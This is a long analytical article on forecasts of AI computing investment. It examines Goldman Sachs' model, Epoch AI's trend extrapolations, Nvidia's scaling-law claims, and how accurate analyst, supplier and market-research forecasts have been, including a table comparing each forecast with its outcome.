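Lee and Greenbaum say the most influential assumption is a different one, how long a chip remains useful. In their model, the $5.1 trillion for compute stays the same whether a chip lasts three years or seven, because the model starts from sales, which already include replacements. Chip life would matter much more to that figure in a model that started from an amount of computing to keep running, since owners would have to replace shorter-lived chips more often. Here, it instead affects depreciation, the part of the cost that owners charge against profit each year. Over the six years, depreciation adds up to $4.0 trillion with a three-year life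 and $2.2 trillion with a seven-year life. Chip life therefore affects whether the investment is profitable, and through that perhaps how much companies invest later, but the model does not calculate the effect on later investment. Of the two assumptions for which Lee and Greenbaum publish a range of results, only the cost of data centres changes the total, which rises from about $7.0 trillion at $11 million per megawatt to $8.2 trillion at $19 million.

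Within six months, Nvidia's own forecast was higher than the model's starting point. The model implies that Nvidia would sell about $496 billion to data centres in 2027. If these sales remain about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, its August 2026 forecast implies roughly $645 billion for nearly the same period, or 30% more. Using that figure in the model raises total investment in 2027 from $1.0 trillion to $1.3 trillion. If the estimates for every year were too low by the same proportion, the six-year total would be $9.9 trillion.

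Lee and Greenbaum call their work a framework for testing assumptions rather than a forecast, and they do not model AI adoption. They also leave out the division of computing between training and inference, where a scaling law might have entered, because they argue that it mainly affects when the investment earns revenue. They assume that buyers respond to cheaper chips by using more computing, so that total spending stays about the same, but they accept that an invention that greatly reduced the computing needed for training and inference could change this.

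The $7.6 trillion figure also depends on suppliers' forecasts. Lee and Greenbaum rely on stock analysts, who rely heavily on Nvidia, which relies on its customers' forecasts. If the cloud companies and AI developers have overestimated their needs, all of these figures will be too high.

### Extending past trends

Epoch AI's method needs no access to order books. Its researchers measure how fast a quantity has grown and ask whether the growth is likely to continue. In August 2025 Epoch AI used this method, in work with the electricity research institute EPRI, to forecast how much power the largest training run would need in 2030. The calculation combines three trends:

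growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in energy efficiency × growth in length of run)

Training compute for the leading models had been growing by a factor of four to five each year. The best AI chips had been doing 40% more computing per unit of energy each year. Training runs had also been getting longer, which reduces the power needed at any one time by spreading the work over more time. Many runs already exceeded 100 days, though, so Epoch AI expected their length to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. Using the middle of each range, the power needed for a run grows by a factor of 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8, each year. Epoch AI's own range for this factor was 2.2 to 2.9, which implies that a run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. It did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power to a single run.

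This is the method most closely related to scaling laws, since training compute is one of its inputs. But that input is the growth in how much compute developers have chosen to use, and the calculation includes no scaling-law exponent. Halving the exponent in the formula of Kaplan and colleagues would therefore leave the result unchanged, although it might well lead developers to use less compute. Epoch AI considered whether developers would keep increasing their training compute. It expected them to, because training compute had kept growing while algorithms became more efficient, and because reasoning models give developers a further use for it in reinforcement learning, the practice on problems that follows initial training.

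Forecasts depend heavily on which years and companies the forecaster measures. Epoch AI first estimated that chip sales were growing 3.3-fold a year, and later 2.5-fold. Compounded over four years, the first rate gives growth of about 119 times and the second about 39 times. A single company's trend is even less reliable. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and had reached almost $40 billion on an annualised basis. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about $640 billion, more than half of the worldwide investment in AI computing that Lee and Greenbaum forecast for 2028.

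### Nvidia's "three scaling laws"

Scaling laws are much more prominent in Nvidia's marketing than in its forecasts. Briski describes three of them in a post on the company's blog, *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*. The first is the established law for training compute. The other two are what Nvidia calls "post-training scaling", the gains from adapting a trained model, and "test-time scaling", the gains from longer reasoning.

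Only the first has a fitted formula, which is in the research paper Briski refers to. She writes that post-training a model for many different uses could take around 30 times the compute of the original training, and that reasoning through a hard question can easily take over 100 times the compute of a single quick answer. Both figures are estimates of how much compute an activity might use. They are not scaling laws, because they don't describe how performance improves as compute increases.

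Harris, in *3 Ways NVIDIA Is Powering the Industrial Revolution*, goes further and writes that the three laws together "explain the demand for GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells). He does not calculate that demand there, which would require knowing how many models companies will adapt, how many questions people will ask and how many of those will be hard. If a hard question takes 100 times the compute of an easy one, the average question takes about twice the compute of an easy one when 1% of questions are hard, and about 21 times when 20% are.

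At least one of Nvidia's historical figures is also difficult to reconcile with independent data. *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra for the Era of AI Reasoning*, a post on its technical blog, reports a 50-million-fold increase in compute requirements from pretraining over five years. As presented, this figure implies that requirements grew about 35-fold each year. Epoch AI measured growth of four to five times a year for leading models. At that rate, compute would increase 1,000 to 3,100 times in five years and would take 11 to 13 years to increase 50 million times.

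### Claims that AI needs 100 times the compute

Huang made his best-known claim of this kind at the March 2025 conference, two months after DeepSeek's cheap model had unsettled investors. He said that because of agents and reasoning, the computation needed was "easily 100x more than we thought we'd need at this time last year". According to Kindig, he reached the figure by multiplying two factors of ten, since a reasoning model generates ten times as many tokens and must generate them ten times faster so that the user does not lose patience.

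The multiplication does not give the total amount of computing. If each token takes the same number of operations, ten times the tokens take ten times the operations, however fast they arrive. The higher speed means the chips must do this work in the same time as before. It adds to the total only if each token then takes up more of a chip's capacity, for instance because the chip can serve fewer users at once. Huang gave no evidence that this adds another factor of ten. He also made his comparison with an earlier expectation that he did not quantify, so nobody can check it directly.

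Huang's market forecast from the same conference, $1 trillion in 2028, provides an indirect check. Kindig expected the four largest technology companies to spend about $330 billion in 2025, so Huang's figure is about three times as much. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement in price-performance, 49% a year, a dollar would buy 3.3 times as much computing after three years. The spending in 2028 would therefore buy about ten times as much computing as the spending in 2025. This is only approximate, because the two spending figures cover different sets of companies, but it is far less than 100 times. The claim may have been part of Huang's reason for optimism, but he cannot have used it as a multiplier in his forecast.

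In August 2026 he made a similar claim about agents. When asked why Nvidia was confident enough to forecast 70% growth, he said that an agent needs "probably 15 to 100 times" as much compute as a person using the same kind of model. This credibly explains why customers want more chips, since agents work through many steps, use tools and can run all day. But supply determined the 70% figure, so the forecast would have been the same whether agents needed 5 or 500 times the compute, as long as customers still wanted more than Nvidia could deliver.

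The range is also too wide to use in a forecast. Huang thought agents had recently come to account for most AI use. If they do half of all tasks, the average task takes about 8 times the compute of a person's request at the low end of his range and about 50 times at the high end. Customers may have better figures for their own agents and use them to plan orders, but neither Nvidia nor Lee and Greenbaum include such a multiplier in a published calculation.

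Neither Nvidia's executives nor the analysts mentioned scaling laws on the August call, even when one analyst asked how self-improving AI would affect demand. Huang's argument had become commercial. He said that AI was now doing useful work, its tokens were profitable, and companies with more compute could sell more tokens.

### Deloitte's four to five times a year

Deloitte's forecast of total demand for compute reuses a trend in training compute. In its predictions for 2026, Deloitte states that demand is rising "at four to five times per year out to 2030". The only source in the accompanying note is Epoch AI's article on the power needs of training, where four to five times a year is the growth in compute used to train individual leading models.

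In the article, Epoch AI estimated total AI capacity separately from the size of the largest training run. It used projections of chip production, capital expenditure and other factors, and found that more than 100 gigawatts was plausible by 2030. It also noted that only about a third of AI's power went to training, and the rest to experiments and inference. The largest training run can grow faster than total capacity for some years if developers devote more of their chips to it or let it run longer.

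Over five years, growth of four to five times a year multiplies demand by 1,000 to 3,100, while growth of 2.5 times a year, the recent trend in chip sales, multiplies it by about 98.

Deloitte's spending forecast does not fit the higher rate either. Deloitte expects investment in AI data centres to rise from between $300 billion and $400 billion in 2025 to about $1 trillion in 2028, or 36% to 49% a year. With price-performance improving 49% a year, the compute bought would grow a little more than twofold a year. For it to grow four to five times a year, a dollar would have to buy roughly three times as much computing each year as it did the year before. Deloitte might be including demand that suppliers cannot meet, but it does not say so, and Epoch AI's article gives no estimate of unmet demand.

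Deloitte also restates Briski's two multipliers more firmly than she did. She estimated that adapting a model for many uses "could take" 30 times the original compute, and Deloitte presents this as an estimate that post-training "uses" 30 times as much. Deloitte also applies her 100-fold figure for challenging questions to models that reason at length in general. It calls the rise to $1 trillion "directionally realistic", citing the demands of post-training and reasoning, along with growing use. Deloitte attributes the $1 trillion figure to Huang in its notes, so both the forecast and much of the argument for it come from Nvidia.

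## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Most published forecasts have been too low since AI spending took off in 2023. Analysts' one-year-ahead forecasts of hyperscaler capex were about 70% of the actual figure, and their two-year-ahead forecast for 2026 looks likely to be about 40% of that year's actual figure. Forecasters who extended the recent trend have done better, but the same method would have failed badly just before the boom.

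Dividing a forecast by the outcome gives a ratio below 1 if the forecast was too low. The outcomes for 2026 and later years aren't known yet, so forecasts for those years can only be compared with more recent forecasts. The ratio then measures how much forecasts have changed, and they may change again.

### Analysts and company guidance

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts' consensus estimates implied that hyperscaler capex would grow about 20% that year. Actual growth exceeded 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives totals of $154 billion for 2023, $241 billion for 2024 and $416 billion for 2025, or growth of 56% and then 73%. Based on these totals, growth of 20% would have brought capex to about 77% of the actual figure in 2024 and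 70% in 2025.

*AI Overdrive* (Cingari, 2026) reported in February that the consensus forecast for 2026 spending had reached $667 billion, $127 billion more than before the companies began announcing their fourth-quarter results. Analysts had thus started the year expecting about $540 billion, or growth of 31%. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) put the consensus at $794 billion by August. If that is right, the forecast from the start of the year will have been 68% of the outcome. Analysts had become more optimistic, but spending would have accelerated too, leaving their forecast about as far off as before.

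Errors were larger over two years. In *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, written in late 2025, Barton put the consensus forecast for 2026 at about $518 billion, 65% more than analysts had expected at the beginning of 2025. This implies that they originally expected about $314 billion, or 40% of the August 2026 estimate. Barton works at the investment firm Coatue, which gains when AI shares rise.

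Forecasts for 2027 have moved even more. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's) found that analysts had raised their 2027 estimates for five companies by an average of 183% since first publishing them. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. The average revision over the past decade was 33%, so capex estimates seem to rise regularly, though that decade includes the first years of the AI boom.

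Even some analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus underestimated companies' spending plans. In November 2025, Chalfin and Pugh, credit analysts at CreditSights, expected five hyperscalers to spend about $600 billion in 2026, and by January they expected about $620 billion. Their estimates for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were well above the consensus, but all three companies then announced plans that exceeded those estimates. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026) raised the forecast for the five companies to $750 billion.

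Company guidance has been closer, as one would expect, because companies control their own spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks this guidance through the year. When Amazon, Alphabet and Meta first gave guidance for 2026, after the year had begun, they planned to spend a combined $505 billion (using the midpoint of each company's range). By October they planned to spend $560 billion, so their first guidance was about 10% below the latest.

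### Market researchers and banks

Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, forecasts worldwide data-centre capex, including spending on servers not used for AI. Hardy (2023) reported in *Worldwide data center capex to hit $400 billion by 2027* that the firm expected growth of 11% and a total of $400 billion in 2027. Spending passed that level in 2024.

The firm then raised its forecast repeatedly. *AI is the Catalyst for Data Center Spending* (Dell'Oro Group, 2024) predicted growth of 18% a year, and *Worldwide Data Center Capex to Grow at a 24 Percent CAGR* (Dell'Oro Group, 2024) predicted 24%. In February 2025, *Data Center Capex to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2029* (Dell'Oro Group, 2025) predicted growth of 21% a year, with annual spending first reaching $1 trillion by 2029. That August, *Data Center Capex to Grow at 21 Percent CAGR Through 2029* (Dell'Oro Group, 2025) raised the 2029 figure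 to $1.2 trillion but warned of a possible short-term slowdown in 2026.

Data center capital spending grew 57% in 2025, to $726 billion, the fastest growth since Dell'Oro began keeping these statistics in 2014, according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026). In March 2026, the firm changed the year it expects spending to reach $1 trillion from 2029 to 2026 (Dell'Oro Group, *Data Center Capex Surges 57 Percent in 2025 as AI Deployments Accelerate*, 2026). Its February 2025 forecast of 21% annual growth, applied to the 2024 level of about $462 billion, implied spending of about $680 billion in 2026, at most 68% of what Dell'Oro now expects for that year.

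Dell'Oro Group's longer forecasts have changed just as quickly. Its forecast of data-centre capital spending in 2030 was $1.7 trillion in February, as reported in Network World's *Data center capex to hit $1.7 trillion by 2030* (2026), and more than $3 trillion by the summer. Dell'Oro Group's *AI to Drive Data Center CAPEX Past $3 Trillion by 2030* attributes the increase to higher guidance from the hyperscalers, larger projections of data-centre power capacity and more expensive components. Higher component prices raise the spending forecast without adding any computing.

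In November 2025, UBS's *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* raised the Swiss bank's estimate of worldwide AI capex from $375 billion to $423 billion for 2025 and from $500 billion to $571 billion for 2026. It also projected $1.3 trillion for 2030. UBS defended these numbers as realistic rather than too bullish, but they already look low compared with estimates from Goldman Sachs. Lee and Greenbaum's model at Goldman puts AI investment in 2026 at $765 billion, while Goldman's economists, who count more companies, estimate about $1 trillion. UBS's figure for 2026 is 75% of the first estimate and 57% of the second, though some of the difference comes from what each bank counts.

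Spending may exceed UBS's total for 2030 by 2027. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion that year, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, though that figure includes spending on things other than AI.

### Suppliers

AMD's estimates of its addressable market are hard to check for accuracy because the company kept changing both the target year and the list of products. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, recalled in November 2025 that AMD had started at $300 billion, then moved to $400 billion and $500 billion. The Next Platform's *AMD* quotes her describing analysts' reaction: "Well, that seems too high, Lisa." AMD's first public figure was lower than she remembered. In June 2023 it forecast that the 2027 market for AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculation, would be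 $150 billion. Six months later it forecast $400 billion for the same year. In October 2024 it forecast $500 billion for 2028.

The revision from $150 billion to $400 billion is the only one in this series that keeps the same year and product, and it shows that the first forecast was far too low. The second will probably be too low as well. Nvidia's guidance in August 2026 implied data-centre revenue of roughly $645 billion over about the same period as calendar 2027. That revenue includes networking equipment and complete systems, which AMD's figure did not, but unless these make up well over a third of it, Nvidia's accelerator sales alone would exceed $400 billion.

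In November 2025 AMD stopped forecasting accelerators alone and instead forecast a $1 trillion market in 2030 for all data-centre computing chips, including ordinary processors and networking chips. By July 2026 it had doubled that estimate to $2 trillion, including $1.4 trillion for accelerators and more than $200 billion for server processors, Outlook Business reported. SentiSense's *AMD lifts its 2030 AI market estimate to $2 trillion* described the $2 trillion in September as a new estimate for AI chips. It is more likely the July estimate, described too narrowly, because otherwise AMD would have raised its accelerator forecast by over 40% in two months.

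TSMC has forecast growth in its AI accelerator revenue twice for the same period, so the two forecasts can be compared directly. In January 2025 it expected this revenue to grow at a rate in the mid-forties percent a year for five years from 2024, which TrendForce's *TSMC Projects 20% Revenue CAGR Over the Next Five Years* (2025) reported as more than 40%. A year later it raised the forecast to the mid-to-high fifties. At 45% a year, revenue in 2029 would be 6.4 times its 2024 level, and at 57% it would be 9.5 times, so the first forecast implied about two thirds as much 2029 revenue as the second. TSMC has also raised its estimate for the whole semiconductor market in 2030 from $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*.

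Nvidia's forecasts have mostly been too low as well. Dell'Oro now expects yearly data-centre spending to reach $1 trillion two years before 2028, the date Huang gave in March 2025. Nvidia later raised its own sales figure from $500 billion to $1 trillion, but much of the increase came from adding a year, since the first figure covered sales to the end of 2026 and the second covered sales to the end of 2027. Nvidia's forecasts for a single quarter are accurate, as they should be when its order book is full. Its guidance for the quarter ending in October 2026 was only 7% too low.

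### The record in one table

The next two parts discuss the table's projections of past trends and its 1990s claim about internet traffic. An asterisk means the forecast is compared with a later estimate because the outcome is not yet known.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome or latest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus | Start of 2024 | Hyperscaler capex of $185 billion in 2024 | $241 billion | 0.77 |
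| Analysts' consensus | Start of 2025 | $289 billion in 2025 | $416 billion | 0.70 |
| Analysts' consensus | Start of 2025 | $314 billion in 2026 | $794 billion* | 0.40 |
| Analysts' consensus | Start of 2026 | $540 billion in 2026 | $794 billion* | 0.68 |
| CreditSights | January 2026 | $620 billion in 2026 | $794 billion* | 0.78 |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | Early 2026 | Own capex of $505 billion in 2026 | $560 billion* | 0.90 |
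| Dell'Oro | Early 2023 | World data-centre capex of $400 billion in 2027 | Over $1 trillion, already in 2026* | Under 0.40 |
| Dell'Oro | February 2025 | About $680 billion in 2026, at 21% a year | Over $1 trillion* | Under 0.68 |
| UBS | November 2025 | World AI capex of $571 billion in 2026 | $765 billion to $1 trillion* | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| AMD | November 2025 | Data-centre computing chips, $1 trillion in 2030 | $2 trillion* | 0.50 |
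| TSMC | January 2025 | AI accelerator revenue in 2029 at 6.4 times the 2024 level | 9.5 times* | 0.67 |
| Nvidia | August 2026 | Revenue of $108 billion in one quarter | $115.8 billion | 0.93 |
| Epoch AI (trend) | February 2026 | Hyperscaler capex of $155.1 billion in one quarter | $156.1 billion | 0.99 |
| Epoch AI (trend) | February 2026 | $770 billion in 2026 | $794 billion* | 0.97 |
| Dean | April 2025 | 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 | 90 to 114 million* | 0.9 to 1.1 |
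| US Department of Commerce | 1998 | Internet traffic growing 12.5-fold a year | About twofold a year | 6.3 |

Dean's forecast, the only one in the table that counts chips rather than money, looks about right so far. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's records imply that 90 million H100-equivalents will be running at the end of 2027 if chips take six months to go into operation, or 114 million if they take three. Rising prices could not have misled Dean as they could a forecaster working in dollars.

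### Do simple trends beat experts?

Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the quarterly capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. The curve rises 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. In February 2026 Epoch AI extended it by one quarter to forecast spending of $155.1 billion. The companies spent $156.1 billion, 0.6% more than forecast, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

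One quarter is not much of a test. The five companies had spent $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, so a forecast of no growth would have been only 10% too low. The projection for all of 2026 is more impressive. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* projected $770 billion when companies and analysts both expected slower growth. The August consensus of $794 billion uses somewhat different definitions, but the trend has clearly come closer than the analysts' earlier forecasts.

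Extrapolation looks less accurate over a longer record. The simplest version assumes that spending will grow at the same rate as it did the year before. Applied to Vanguard's figures, this rule predicts $377 billion for 2025, or 91% of actual spending, and $718 billion for 2026, or 92% of Vanguard's estimate of $777 billion. Analysts did much worse in both years. For 2024, however, the rule predicts $149 billion, because capex had fallen 3% in 2023. That is only 62% of what the companies spent, while the analysts' forecast was 77% of it. The rule also overestimates spending by 25% for 2023 ($193 billion against an actual $154 billion) and by 11% for 2022.

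The rule was more accurate than the experts in the two years when the boom continued, but less accurate in the year it began. A more careful extrapolation would have had the same problem. Epoch AI's curve starts in the second quarter of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. Nobody could have known then that a new trend was starting, so an analyst fitting a curve in early 2023 would have had little reason to leave out the slower growth before it.

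Analysts may have been extrapolating too, but from more years of growth. In Vanguard's figures, capex grew by an average of 17% a year in the three years before 2024, and the consensus at the start of 2024 implied growth of about 20%. The equivalent figures were 23% and about 20% for 2025, and 38% and about 31% for 2026. The forecasts were roughly what a three-year average would have produced, though three pairs of numbers cannot prove that analysts reason this way. Averaging over several years is safer when growth is erratic, but the forecasts lag when growth accelerates.

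Epoch AI also extrapolated the finances of the five hyperscalers, whose cash from operations was growing about 23% a year and whose cash capex was growing about 70%. If both trends continued, the group's free cash flow, the money left after capex, would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026. Judging by Fitzgerald's figures for four of the companies (all but Oracle), this seems to have been about right. Their combined free cash flow over the latest 12 months fell from $151 billion to $62 billion in that quarter, which means the quarter was about $88 billion worse than the same quarter of 2025. They had averaged about $52 billion a quarter in the year up to that 2025 quarter, so their free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was probably negative.

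The same method was poor at predicting individual companies. It predicted that free cash flow would turn negative in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, but both were already negative in the third quarter of 2026. A fine and spending to build up chip inventory contributed to Alphabet's result. Such events tend to even out across a group of companies, which is one reason to trust an industry-wide trend more than a single company's.

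### Forecasts that were too high

The best-known overestimate of demand for digital infrastructure dates from the late 1990s. Telecoms executives, especially at WorldCom and its subsidiary UUNET, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in a 1998 report. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, then researchers at AT&T, collected what measurements they could find and concluded that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the rate the executives claimed, but only eightfold at the rate Odlyzko and Coffman estimated.

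Odlyzko and Coffman found that traffic had grown at roughly the claimed rate for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when ordinary households were first going online. People kept quoting the rate after growth had slowed. Telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone could use for years, and many of them went bankrupt, including WorldCom. Traffic growth of 100% a year would have been a great success by almost any other standard, but it could not pay for networks planned around 1,150%.

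The mistake was to extend a real trend from an unusual period. That warning applies most directly to figures for AI use. UBS supported its forecast partly by citing Google's report that use of its Gemini models, measured in tokens, had risen 130-fold in 18 months. That is about 26-fold a year, from a low starting point, and is unlikely to last. UBS's own forecast grows at only 25% a year. Capex is also much easier to check than traffic was, because hyperscalers report it to regulators every quarter, whereas carriers kept their traffic data private.

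Some forecasts in the present boom have also been too high, mostly those for particular products or projects. The market for contract chip manufacturing grew 6% in 2024, less than TSMC had originally projected, although TSMC's own revenue grew 30%. In early 2023 Dell'Oro Group expected edge computing, which uses small data centres close to users, to take 8% of data-centre infrastructure spending by 2027. Within six months it had cut that forecast because convincing uses were slow to appear, according to its *Near-Term Cloud and Enterprise Capex Growth Expected to Decelerate*.

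Microsoft's plans changed more sharply. In late 2024 it slowed construction of data centres, abandoned leases on gigawatts of capacity and told investors that its capex growth would slow. It reversed that guidance a quarter later, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and its capex rose 56% in 2025. Forecasts that counted the abandoned leases as future capacity were therefore too high, while those based on the guidance of slower growth were too low. In October 2026 Microsoft again lowered its expected spending, by $5 billion, but it did so because outside companies were late in delivering capacity, so the cut is weak evidence about demand.

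AI developers' commitments are the least firm of these numbers. Altman said in late 2025 that OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. Spread evenly, the earlier commitment would come to about $875 billion over five years. The newer figure is nearly a third lower, which suggests that OpenAI reduced its plans, unless it had always intended to spend most of the money after 2030.

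Failed projects do not necessarily lower the industry's total spending. While chips and powered buildings are scarce, another company will usually take the ones a failed project gives up. Forecasts of total spending can therefore prove too low in the same year that many individual announcements prove too high, and a forecaster who adds up announced projects can overestimate the total. If the shortages ended, cancellations would start to reduce total spending.

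### Why the errors were mostly in one direction

Analysts rely heavily on what companies tell them. The consensus for 2026 rose from $465 billion to $527 billion as the hyperscalers reported their results for the third quarter of 2025, and rose by another $127 billion when they reported for the fourth. Chalfin and Pugh changed their estimate by only $20 billion between November and January, then added $130 billion within weeks once they had the companies' new guidance. If analysts wait for guidance, their forecasts will be too low whenever the guidance is too low, and will fall even further short for years that no company has yet discussed.

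Companies have reasons to forecast their spending cautiously. Barron's reports that Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised the top of its 2026 spending range from $190 billion to $205 billion. Executives who expect that reaction may prefer to start low and raise the figure when they also have good results to announce. They also can't be sure that suppliers will deliver, as Microsoft's experience in October shows.

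A second cause is that analysts expect growth to return to normal soon. In late 2025, when hyperscaler capex was growing 75% a year, they expected the rate to fall to 25% by the end of 2026. By Fitzgerald's count, it was 84% in the third quarter of 2026. In January 2026 analysts expected the five companies to spend $1.14 trillion over 2026 and 2027, according to 赵 (*高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*). They then expected $540 billion for 2026, which leaves about $600 billion for 2027, or growth of only 11%. 龙 (*AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*) reported that by June they had raised the 2027 estimate to about $920 billion, but this was still growth of just 22% because they had also raised the estimate for 2026. By August the 2027 estimate was above $1 trillion.

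TSMC's first forecast also assumed that growth would slow sharply right after a boom. In January 2025, TSMC expected AI accelerator revenue to double that year, after tripling in 2024. Its forecast for average growth over five years was 45% a year, so if revenue doubled in the first year, growth would have to average about 34% in the other four.

Analysts had good reasons to expect a slowdown each year, though so far they have been early every time. Capex had fallen as recently as 2023, and by February 2026 it was on course to use about 92% of the hyperscalers' cash from operations, a larger share than in the dot-com boom. Spending cannot grow three times as fast as operating cash for long unless the companies borrow the difference.

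The published consensus may also be more cautious than investors are. Goldman Sachs considers its own 2027 forecast, which is above the consensus, closer to what investors expect. If investors do expect more than the consensus, the gap between consensus and outcome exaggerates how surprised the market was. Analysts also seem to have been reluctant to accept large numbers. By Su's account, they found AMD's market estimates too large to believe, but the estimates turned out to be roughly right or too small.

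Rising component costs also account for some of the error. A forecaster who correctly predicted the number of servers in 2026 would still have underestimated spending, because memory prices rose so much. Dell'Oro Group also said in June 2026 that some buyers may have brought purchases forward to avoid further price rises. Such purchases raise this year's total and lower a later year's, which could make today's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 too high.

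The table also provides less evidence than its 16 rows might imply. Analysts, Dell'Oro, UBS, AMD, TSMC and Nvidia were all forecasting spending by mostly the same few companies in the same three years. When those companies decided to spend more, all the forecasts became too low together, so the errors are closer to one large error than to a dozen independent ones. People who own AI shares also have a motive to collect examples of forecasts that were too low, as Coatue did.

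Even the figures for actual spending depend on definitions. Fitzgerald counts $210 billion of capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. 中财网's *北美云厂资本开支翻倍 AI算力链迎全球共振* (2026) gives $201 billion for the same companies and quarter, up 108%. The figures probably differ because Fitzgerald includes finance leases, a way of buying equipment in instalments. The 24-percentage-point difference in growth is about two thirds of the 36-point error in analysts' forecast for 2024. Goldman's economists estimate that the usual hyperscaler total leaves out about $200 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026 and overstates AI investment inside the United States by about as much.

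Dividing each new consensus forecast by 0.7 would have corrected for the bias quite well in 2024, 2025 and, it seems, 2026, but it makes a forecast that is already too high even less accurate. If analysts forecast growth of 20% and spending turns out to be flat, as it nearly was in 2023, their forecast is 20% too high and the corrected one is 71% too high.

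## Has computing demand grown as fast as training runs?

No, the world's AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, while the compute behind leading training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year. Spending has grown more slowly than either, and the number of tokens processed has grown much faster. These rates are compatible because they measure different things.

The table lists them in order, with spending also converted into compute. The conversion assumes that price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 or 1.49 a year, two rates Epoch AI has used. Most of the figures are Epoch AI's own. The supercomputer figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes the token figure from Google and the newsletter Exponential View.

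| Quantity | Period | Growth a year | Growth a year in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | Year to May 2026 | About 10 times | Unknown, because some tokens need far more compute than others |
| Training compute of leading language models | Since 2020 | 5 times (4 to 6) | 5 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 2023 to late 2026 | 4 times | 5.2 to 6 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | As of late 2026 | 3 times | 3.9 to 4.5 times |
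| OpenAI's computing capacity | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| World's installed AI chips | 2025 | About 3 times | About 3 times |
| AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2022 | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
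| Hyperscaler capex | Since early 2023 | 1.7 times | 2.2 to 2.5 times |

OpenAI's figures are consistent with the conversion from spending to compute. Its spending grew threefold, which should buy about four times the compute, and its capacity grew about fourfold. The converted figure is less certain for Anthropic because Anthropic rents most of its chips and rents rose in 2026.

The higher figure for chip sales includes the surge of 2023 and has a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 times. The installed stock grew faster than recent sales because it was still small compared with chip sales in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow toward that rate, to about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027.

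### Why training runs can grow faster than the total

Even the largest training run uses a tiny part of the world's computing, so the largest runs can grow faster than the total for years. Epoch AI's sales records imply that about 10 million H100-equivalents were running in the middle of 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Each can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at peak. At a third of that speed, all of them together would have taken less than a day to do the 5 × 10²⁶ operations of Grok 4's training, although no network could have joined them into one machine.

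Training compute has also grown faster than the machines it runs on. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the remaining factor of two came from other sources, such as longer runs, better use of the hardware or less precise arithmetic, which chips can do faster. The comparison is rough because the supercomputer data cover only 10% to 20% of existing capacity.

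### How 1.7 times the money bought 2.7 times the computing

Hyperscaler capex rose 73% in 2025, but the AI chips sold that year had 2.7 times the computing power of those sold in 2024. New computing power per dollar of capex therefore rose 56%. Better price-performance would explain only part of that rise if it improved at Epoch AI's usual figure of about 30% a year. Together with the growth in capex, it would have increased the computing power sold 2.2-fold, and the actual total was a little over 20% higher than that.

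Part of the gap could come from a change in what the hyperscalers buy, since capex also pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary servers. With that included, the equation for spending and compute has three factors:

growth in compute added = growth in capex × growth in AI chips' share of capex × growth in compute per dollar of chips

Epoch AI's records of individual chips make it possible to estimate the last factor. In the first three quarters of 2025, buyers around the world spent about $135 billion on AI chips, compared with $73 billion in the same months of 2024. They spent 1.84 times as much and got 2.84 times as much computing power, so compute per dollar rose 54%, far more than in a typical year.

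The reason is that buyers switched to a new generation of chips in 2025. In these records, an H100 costs $25,000. Its successor, the B200, costs $37,000 but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so its price per H100-equivalent is about $14,600. Google also bought many more of its own TPUs, and it pays its supplier only about $4,400 per H100-equivalent for the TPU v6e. Years without such a switch should bring smaller gains.

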